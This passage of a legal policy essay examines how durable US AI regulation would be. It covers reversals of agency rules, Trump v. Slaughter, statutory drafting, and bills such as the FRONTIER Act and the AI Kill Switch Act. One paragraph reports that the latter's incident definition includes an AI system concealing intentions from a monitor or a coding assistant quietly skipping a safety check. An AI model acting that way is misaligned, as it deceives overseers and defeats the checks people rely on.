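- The FCC went back to treating broadband as a telecommunications service in 2024.
- The Labor Department changed its mind about whether certain regional union bodies must file financial reports. It extended the duty to them in 2003 and withdrew it in 2010.
- The Education Department set limits on student debt for career training programmes, withdrew them in 2019 and restored them in 2023.

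Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, but none came quickly. The Labor Department's took 22 months from the president's inauguration, the Education Department's two changes took 29 and 33 months, and the FCC's took 40 months. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* summarises Bressman and Stack's explanation that rulemaking is costly and an agency that has won in court has little reason to start again. The procedures that slow down a new AI rule would therefore also slow down any later attempt to reverse it.

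A change counts as a reversal in the study only if the new legal reading is wholly inconsistent with the old one, so a change of policy under the same reading is not a reversal. For instance, the Fish and Wildlife Service repeatedly added and removed federal protection for the grey wolf, but it never gave up the legal reading that the court had upheld. Bressman and Stack also discuss an earlier study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, who found 462 mostly small revisions to about 180 rules over several decades.

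By this definition, dropping the AI Diffusion Rule would not count as a reversal, because Commerce still claims the power to control exports of chips and models. Neither would the FDA's decision in 2026 to stop enforcing its rules against some software for doctors. The study is good evidence that agencies seldom change their view of what a statute means, but much weaker evidence that their rules last, especially rules no court has reviewed. It also ends before President Trump's second term, in which he has sought far more repeals.

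### The memorandum of April 2025

In an April 9, 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to check their existing rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, *West Virginia v. EPA*, *Jarkesy* and *Ohio v. EPA*. They were to repeal any unlawful rules, without public comment where possible.

An agency normally has to take public comments before issuing or repealing a rule. The APA allows an exception for "good cause", such as when comments are unnecessary. According to the memorandum, comments on an unlawful rule serve no purpose because the agency could not keep the rule whatever people said.

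Agencies can use the good-cause exception to repeal a rule without public comment if a court has already held it unlawful, but most of the rules at issue have never had such a ruling. Since *Loper Bright*, courts do not defer to an agency's own view that its rule is unlawful, and they have usually interpreted the good-cause exception narrowly. The end of *Chevron* also does not make a rule unlawful if a court upheld it under the old test, because those rulings still stand. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end a programme protecting immigrants who had arrived as children, because the government had called the programme illegal without considering whether to keep part of it or how many people depended on it.

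The memorandum has had little visible effect on AI, where there were few binding federal rules to repeal. It matters more because later presidents could copy its method. If an agency used it to repeal a safety rule for driverless trucks, a union that showed injury would have a good chance of getting the rule temporarily restored, because skipping public comment is one of the easier mistakes to prove.

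### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Some agencies that deal with AI have several commissioners instead of a single head. Congress made many of these commissions partly independent by letting the president dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In 2025, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming any such reason.

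On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The same reasoning probably applies to dozens of other commissions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. The Court left open whether the president may directly dismiss lower officials appointed by an agency's leaders.

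Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had left lower courts to deal with the resulting chaos. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but, like the dissenters, suggested that Congress might never have given the commissions so much power if they had not been independent. He added that Congress would find it hard to take the power back, since a president would probably veto the attempt.

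The ruling makes some AI measures less durable than others. Commissioners who vote as the president wishes can quickly change guidance, enforcement priorities and orders against single companies. In December 2025, after Slaughter's removal, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping users write fake reviews. The order was about a year old, and such orders usually last 20 years. The FTC's general rule against fake reviews, which covers those written by AI, is still in force. New commissioners would have to go through a full rulemaking to repeal it, even if the president can dismiss them.

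### Whether statutes are always safer

The quickest routes in the first table cannot undo a statute. A president cannot revoke it, an agency cannot repeal it, and the Congressional Review Act does not apply to it. Federal statutes are especially hard to change because both houses must agree and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The exclusions that Congress wrote for health software in 2016 have outlasted the FDA's 2022 interpretation of them and should outlast its 2026 interpretation.

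But a statute doesn't always last longer than an agency's rule or order. Colorado's act never took effect, while the crash-reporting order, which NHTSA could have cancelled at any time, has applied for more than five years. State legislatures can act much faster than Congress. Colorado passed its replacement act within five weeks of xAI's lawsuit, faster than any federal agency could have repealed an ordinary rule with public comment. Unlike a federal agency's rule, a state statute can also be preempted by federal law.

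A federal statute can go unenforced too. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction for the rest of the year while he negotiated a sale.

Statutes with an end date can lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it about six weeks later, in the bill that ended a government shutdown.

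NHTSA's current leaders could drop the crash-reporting order, but they could not remove the agency's power to require the reports, which comes from the vehicle safety statute. The next administration could then send the same order to the same companies without asking Congress.

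## Writing a statute so that AI rules made under it survive

NHTSA's power to demand crash reports has lasted because Congress stated it plainly and gave it to a named department. Congress could do the same for frontier models. A careful drafter can answer in advance most of the legal arguments that companies make against agency rules, although no wording can make a reluctant administration write or enforce those rules.

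### The clauses and the attacks they answer

Several agencies have some claim to regulate AI. If a statute divides the job among them without saying who does what, a company can argue that Congress never gave the power to the agency that used it. The statute can avoid this by naming an official and expressly giving that official the power to restrict models, which also does much to satisfy the major questions doctrine. If a department head appoints the official, the statute should let the department head review the official's decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that officials appointed this way cannot make final decisions for the executive branch.

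Judging by the cases since *Loper Bright*, courts will usually uphold an agency's definitions of key terms if the statute expressly lets the agency define them. But if the statute has no definitions of its own, there is nothing to enforce until the agency acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 statute on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A safer statute includes a workable definition and lets the agency refine it.

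The statute should also state what harm the agency must prevent and what it must weigh. This protects the statute against the claim that Congress improperly delegated its legislative power. Drafters should specify whether the agency is to consider cost, because courts will otherwise infer this from the wording. The Supreme Court faulted the EPA for ignoring cost under the words "appropriate and necessary", but in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) it held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

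Computing power is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations. The statute can set an initial threshold, state its purpose and let the agency raise or lower it by rule. Without that express permission, an agency that lowered the threshold would lose in court, because the statute would clearly set the number.

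Findings are statements at the start of an act that describe the problem Congress saw. They can't save a statute that goes beyond Congress's powers, but they help in close cases. The Supreme Court relied heavily on evidence Congress had gathered when it upheld, 5–4, a law requiring cable companies to carry local television channels (*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, 1997). Findings about AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks would help the government if a developer claimed that a limit on its model restricted speech. They would also show a judge that Congress knew how large a power it was granting.

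A statute can set deadlines for an agency's rules, but if the agency misses one, usually all anyone can do is sue for a new timetable. Congress used a better method in 1984, when it was tired of waiting for the EPA to regulate hazardous waste. It banned the burial of untreated waste from fixed dates unless the agency had set treatment standards by then, which gave industry a reason to want the standards. An AI statute could likewise impose a strict default duty until the agency's rules replace it. It could also let the agency issue interim rules first and take comments afterwards. The drafters must state this outright, because the APA allows later statutes to change the APA's procedures only if they do so expressly.

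The Clean Air Act is a good model for court review. Challengers to a national rule have 60 days from publication to petition the D.C. Circuit, and nobody may challenge the rule later in an enforcement case. Similar wording in an AI statute would stop a newly founded company from suing years afterwards, which *Corner Post* otherwise allows, and would stop a defendant from contesting the agency's reading of the statute, which *McLaughlin* otherwise allows. The Clean Air Act does permit a later petition based on grounds that arose after the 60 days.

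Finally, the agency needs money that a hostile Congress or president cannot easily withhold. A clause that only authorises spending provides nothing until Congress appropriates the money. Congress has a lot of freedom to fund an agency in other ways. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld, 7–2, the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of through annual appropriations. Fees from developers, like those that pay for FDA reviews, are a more familiar choice.

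### One clause, written twice

Suppose Congress passed this sentence:

> The Secretary of Commerce may take appropriate measures to prevent the release of unsafe AI models.

The Secretary then issues a rule requiring government approval before anyone releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer sues. Compare a longer version, written for this example:

> (a) No developer may release a covered model without the Secretary of Commerce's approval. The Secretary may refuse approval, or attach conditions, only on a written finding that release would create a substantial risk of catastrophic harm that outweighs the model's expected benefits.
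>
> (b) "Catastrophic harm" means more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of the model, as the Secretary further defines those terms by regulation.
>
> (c) A "covered model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower that figure, or add a test of capability, to cover the models likely to create the risk in (a) and no others.
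>
> (d) The Secretary shall decide an application within 30 days. The Secretary shall issue interim rules on applications within 120 days of enactment, without prior notice and comment, and final rules within 18 months.
>
> (e) Only the D.C. Circuit may review a rule or decision under this section, on a petition filed within 60 days. No court may review its validity in an enforcement case.

| What the court asks | Short clause | Long clause |
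|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier decision settle it? | No | No |
| Do the words clearly answer it? | No. "Unsafe" could mean biased, unreliable or catastrophic, and "appropriate measures" could mean a warning label | Yes, on whether approval is necessary |
| Did Congress leave the choice to the agency? | Perhaps, since "appropriate" is flexible | Yes, for the details of the harms and for the threshold |
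| Does the agency need clearer authority for so large a power? | Yes, and the developer probably wins here | No, because (a) grants it |
| Does the statute guide the agency enough? | Probably, but only just | Yes |
| Did the agency give good reasons? | Hard to judge, with no criteria to judge by | The court compares the finding with (a) |

As the last row shows, a more precise clause gives companies more to challenge, because they can accuse the agency of getting wrong anything it must find or weigh. The long clause would be much more likely to survive an attack on the agency's authority, but the Secretary would still need staff who could compare a model's risks with its benefits within 30 days.

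The drafter must also decide what happens if the agency has not ruled when the 30 days run out. If silence counted as approval, a small agency would let most models through. The Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of a framework under which developers could release a model if the government's testing center had not finished in time. If silence counted as refusal, a Secretary could block a developer just by doing nothing, so the developer would need a way to get to court quickly.

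### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and the Supreme Court has long required Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it lets an agency fill in the details. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let trade groups write codes of "fair competition" for their own industries, subject to the president's approval.

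*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) tested whether the Court would become stricter about delegation. A 1996 statute makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum, and the FCC calculates the rate each quarter from figures that a private company prepares. The Fifth Circuit held that combining a loose delegation with a private administrator was unconstitutional.

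The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The statute requires the FCC to raise what is "sufficient" for the fund's purposes. She read this as both a minimum and a maximum, because an agency that raised more than enough would be breaking the law. The majority held that the statute did not need a numerical cap, and that the private company could help because it worked under the FCC, which kept the final decision. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, objected that the statute let an agency decide the size of a tax.

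After this decision, even a standard as loose as "unsafe" would probably pass, since the Court has accepted phrases like the "public interest". But the Court expects more guidance when a statute grants more power, and control over the release of every frontier model would be a great deal of power. The Court's test would become stricter if two justices from the majority joined the three dissenters, and a licensing law with no criteria could give them a reason to. Drafters therefore have good reason to list the harms and the factors to weigh, as they would anyway to satisfy the major questions doctrine.

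Several AI proposals rely on private testers. Under *Consumers' Research*, a private body may test models and recommend action if an official can reject its advice. A statute that let private testers block a release themselves would be much easier to challenge in court.

### Constitutional objections to licensing models

A developer could call a licence requirement a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. If it is, the leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system because it did not assure cinemas of a quick decision from a judge. The Court required the censor to act within a short fixed period and to carry the burden of proof in court. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court was less strict about a licence for adult bookshops because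 the city applied neutral criteria that did not depend on what a book said.

A drafter can bring an AI licence closer to the bookshop case by basing its criteria on what a model can do, such as help someone make a nerve agent, and never on the opinions in its answers. The government can also cite the recent TikTok case, in which the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law, because Congress had acted on a national-security concern unrelated to what people said on the app.

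Inspections can also violate the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Inspectors need less permission in a few industries that the Court considers closely regulated, such as gun dealing and mining, but a judge might not put AI among them. A statute that sends government evaluators into AI companies should let a company take an objection to a judge before it faces a penalty for refusing.

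A developer might also argue that Congress cannot regulate a model that a company uses only in-house. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools partly because the statute did not require any link to interstate commerce. Drafters usually avoid this problem by writing the link into a definition. The argument is weak even without that language, because a frontier model takes billions of dollars of equipment to train and does commercial work.

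### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill relies on private firms, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the largest developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by type of incident and a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

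The emergency procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and may renew it on new findings.
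4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful.

Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. If the Secretary let a provisional order run out after 45 days, a company could lose six weeks of sales and never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Read literally, the exception does not cover a claim like Anthropic's against the Department of War, that officials used a valid power to punish a company for its speech. A judge might well read the exception more broadly, but adding a phrase to cover such claims would remove the doubt.

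In another respect, the bill protects companies better than current law. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use a private export letter for that purpose, and a developer that received one could go to court. Officials could still try to label their reason as something else, such as foreign access.

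The ordinary rules have weaker protection than the emergency orders. The bill sets no special deadline or court for challenges to them, so the APA's general provisions would apply. A developer that first met the size thresholds in 2032 could choose its court and sue as late as 2038. Several other provisions would cause trouble:

- The Under Secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, although the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms. If efficient training produced a dangerous model below the line, only Congress could bring it within the act.
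- That power refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which the bill numbers. A judge would almost certainly treat "(l)" as the twelfth definition, but a company with a lot at stake might still raise it.
- The duty to hire a licensed assessor begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. An administration that licensed nobody could postpone the duty indefinitely.
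- Developers' fees would pay only for a registration scheme. Unlike an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the July bill authorises no money for the testing center.

The bill contains no findings either. It describes the Under Secretary's post in one line of the definitions, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this. But the bill itself sets many of the duties. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks within a year and report critical incidents within 72 hours, whether or not the agency had finished its rules. Fines for breaking these duties would go through a court, so *SEC v. Jarkesy* would not bar them.

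Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version does not carry Obernolte's name. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it still relies on outside assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards, but no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, deals only with shutting AI systems down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

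| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a listed incident, in proportion to it |
| Deadline for the main rules | 180 days | 90 days |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit |
| Review inside the department | Decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
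| Review in court | Final orders only, in the Washington district court | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Largest fine per day | $10 million, through a court | $20 million, imposed by the department |

The 90-day deadline is unrealistic for a rule that needs public comment, and the bill does not expressly exempt the department from taking comments. Courts usually hold that an agency can still act after missing a deadline, so the rule would probably be late but not void.

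The bill lets the Secretary update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers, but not the definition of an incident, which is where most disputes would arise. An incident can be ten deaths, but it can also be a system concealing an "intention" from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Under that wording, a coding assistant that quietly skipped a safety check might qualify even if nobody was harmed. Because the bill does not delegate this definition to the agency, a judge would have to decide what a software system's intention is. The requirement that the Secretary respond in proportion would limit the damage.

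The bill does not set a standard of review, so the APA's usual grounds would apply. The in-house fines are open to challenge under *Jarkesy*, although a fine for lacking a required shutdown system looks fairly close to the technical safety fines that the Supreme Court still allows.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than either House bill by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system with help from outside assessors. An express licence requirement removes the main objection Mark and Scher raised to licensing under existing statutes. Lawsuits would instead focus on whether the requirement is an unconstitutional prior restraint, and therefore on the approval criteria and the time allowed for a decision. Unless the act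 set its own route for judicial review, a developer whose application was rejected could sue under the APA, while one still waiting for a decision would have to sue over the delay.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

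The act's most unusual clause would let the government's testing center hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A court would not find such a power in a general instruction to make AI safe, so the sponsors were right to spell it out. They will need an equally clear standard for how fast is too fast. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the act's biggest problem. Interim rules would shorten the wait, but they would be based on less evidence.

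### California's SB 53

California took another approach in September 2025, when its legislature wrote the duties itself in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains.

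Under this design, a company has no agency rule to challenge, so it cannot argue that an agency lacked evidence or failed to answer comments. It can still challenge the statute on constitutional grounds, and Congress can override it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas. It is unclear whether a law already in force would count as new, and a judge would have to decide without help from an agency because the bill does not delegate the question to one.

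The design's weakness is that only the legislature can change the thresholds. A state department must recommend updates each year from 2027 but cannot make them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a stronger agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it.

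Like California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Such a statute may last partly because it requires little that companies were not already doing.

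Federal drafters have borrowed from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the Great American AI Act's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike the state laws', did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill added that requirement. Shared definitions let a company prepare one set of documents, and a judge's interpretation of a term in one statute is likely to influence how others read it elsewhere.

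### Arguments against a broad grant of power

Critics fear that an agency with wide powers will end up serving the companies it regulates. This risk is obvious with the FRONTIER Act's assessors, because the developer picks its assessor and the bill makes the assessor immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups told Senate leaders in September 2026 that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). To guard against company influence, the bill requires assessors to prove their independence and takes away their licences if models they passed turn out to be unsafe.

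Keeping the decisions in Congress does not avoid capture, because companies lobby there too. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill would make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If passed, such a statute would be far harder to undo than a weak agency rule.

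The danger of abuse is harder to answer. A president who controls the agency could use a licensing power to favour some developers and punish others, and Judge Lin's findings about the Department of War show that this worry is realistic. Written findings, short time limits and a judge who can act quickly reduce the risk, but they also make it slower to stop a model that really is dangerous. That is presumably why the FRONTIER Act keeps courts out of the first 45 days. The Act could have let a judge hear a claim of retaliation during that period and left the technical dispute until later.

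*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that would give officials less power to abuse. Developers could seek voluntary certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Nobody would need permission to release a model. But the developers most likely to cut corners could stay out, so the proposal depends on how much they fear being sued.

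The last objection is that rules lock in old technology, as the 1972 rule on warning triangles did for driverless trucks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill leaves technical methods to the licensed assessors instead of fixing them in law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also calls private assessors more agile than a federal regulator. This answers the objection for test methods, but not for the one-way threshold, which is the part of the bill most likely to go out of date.
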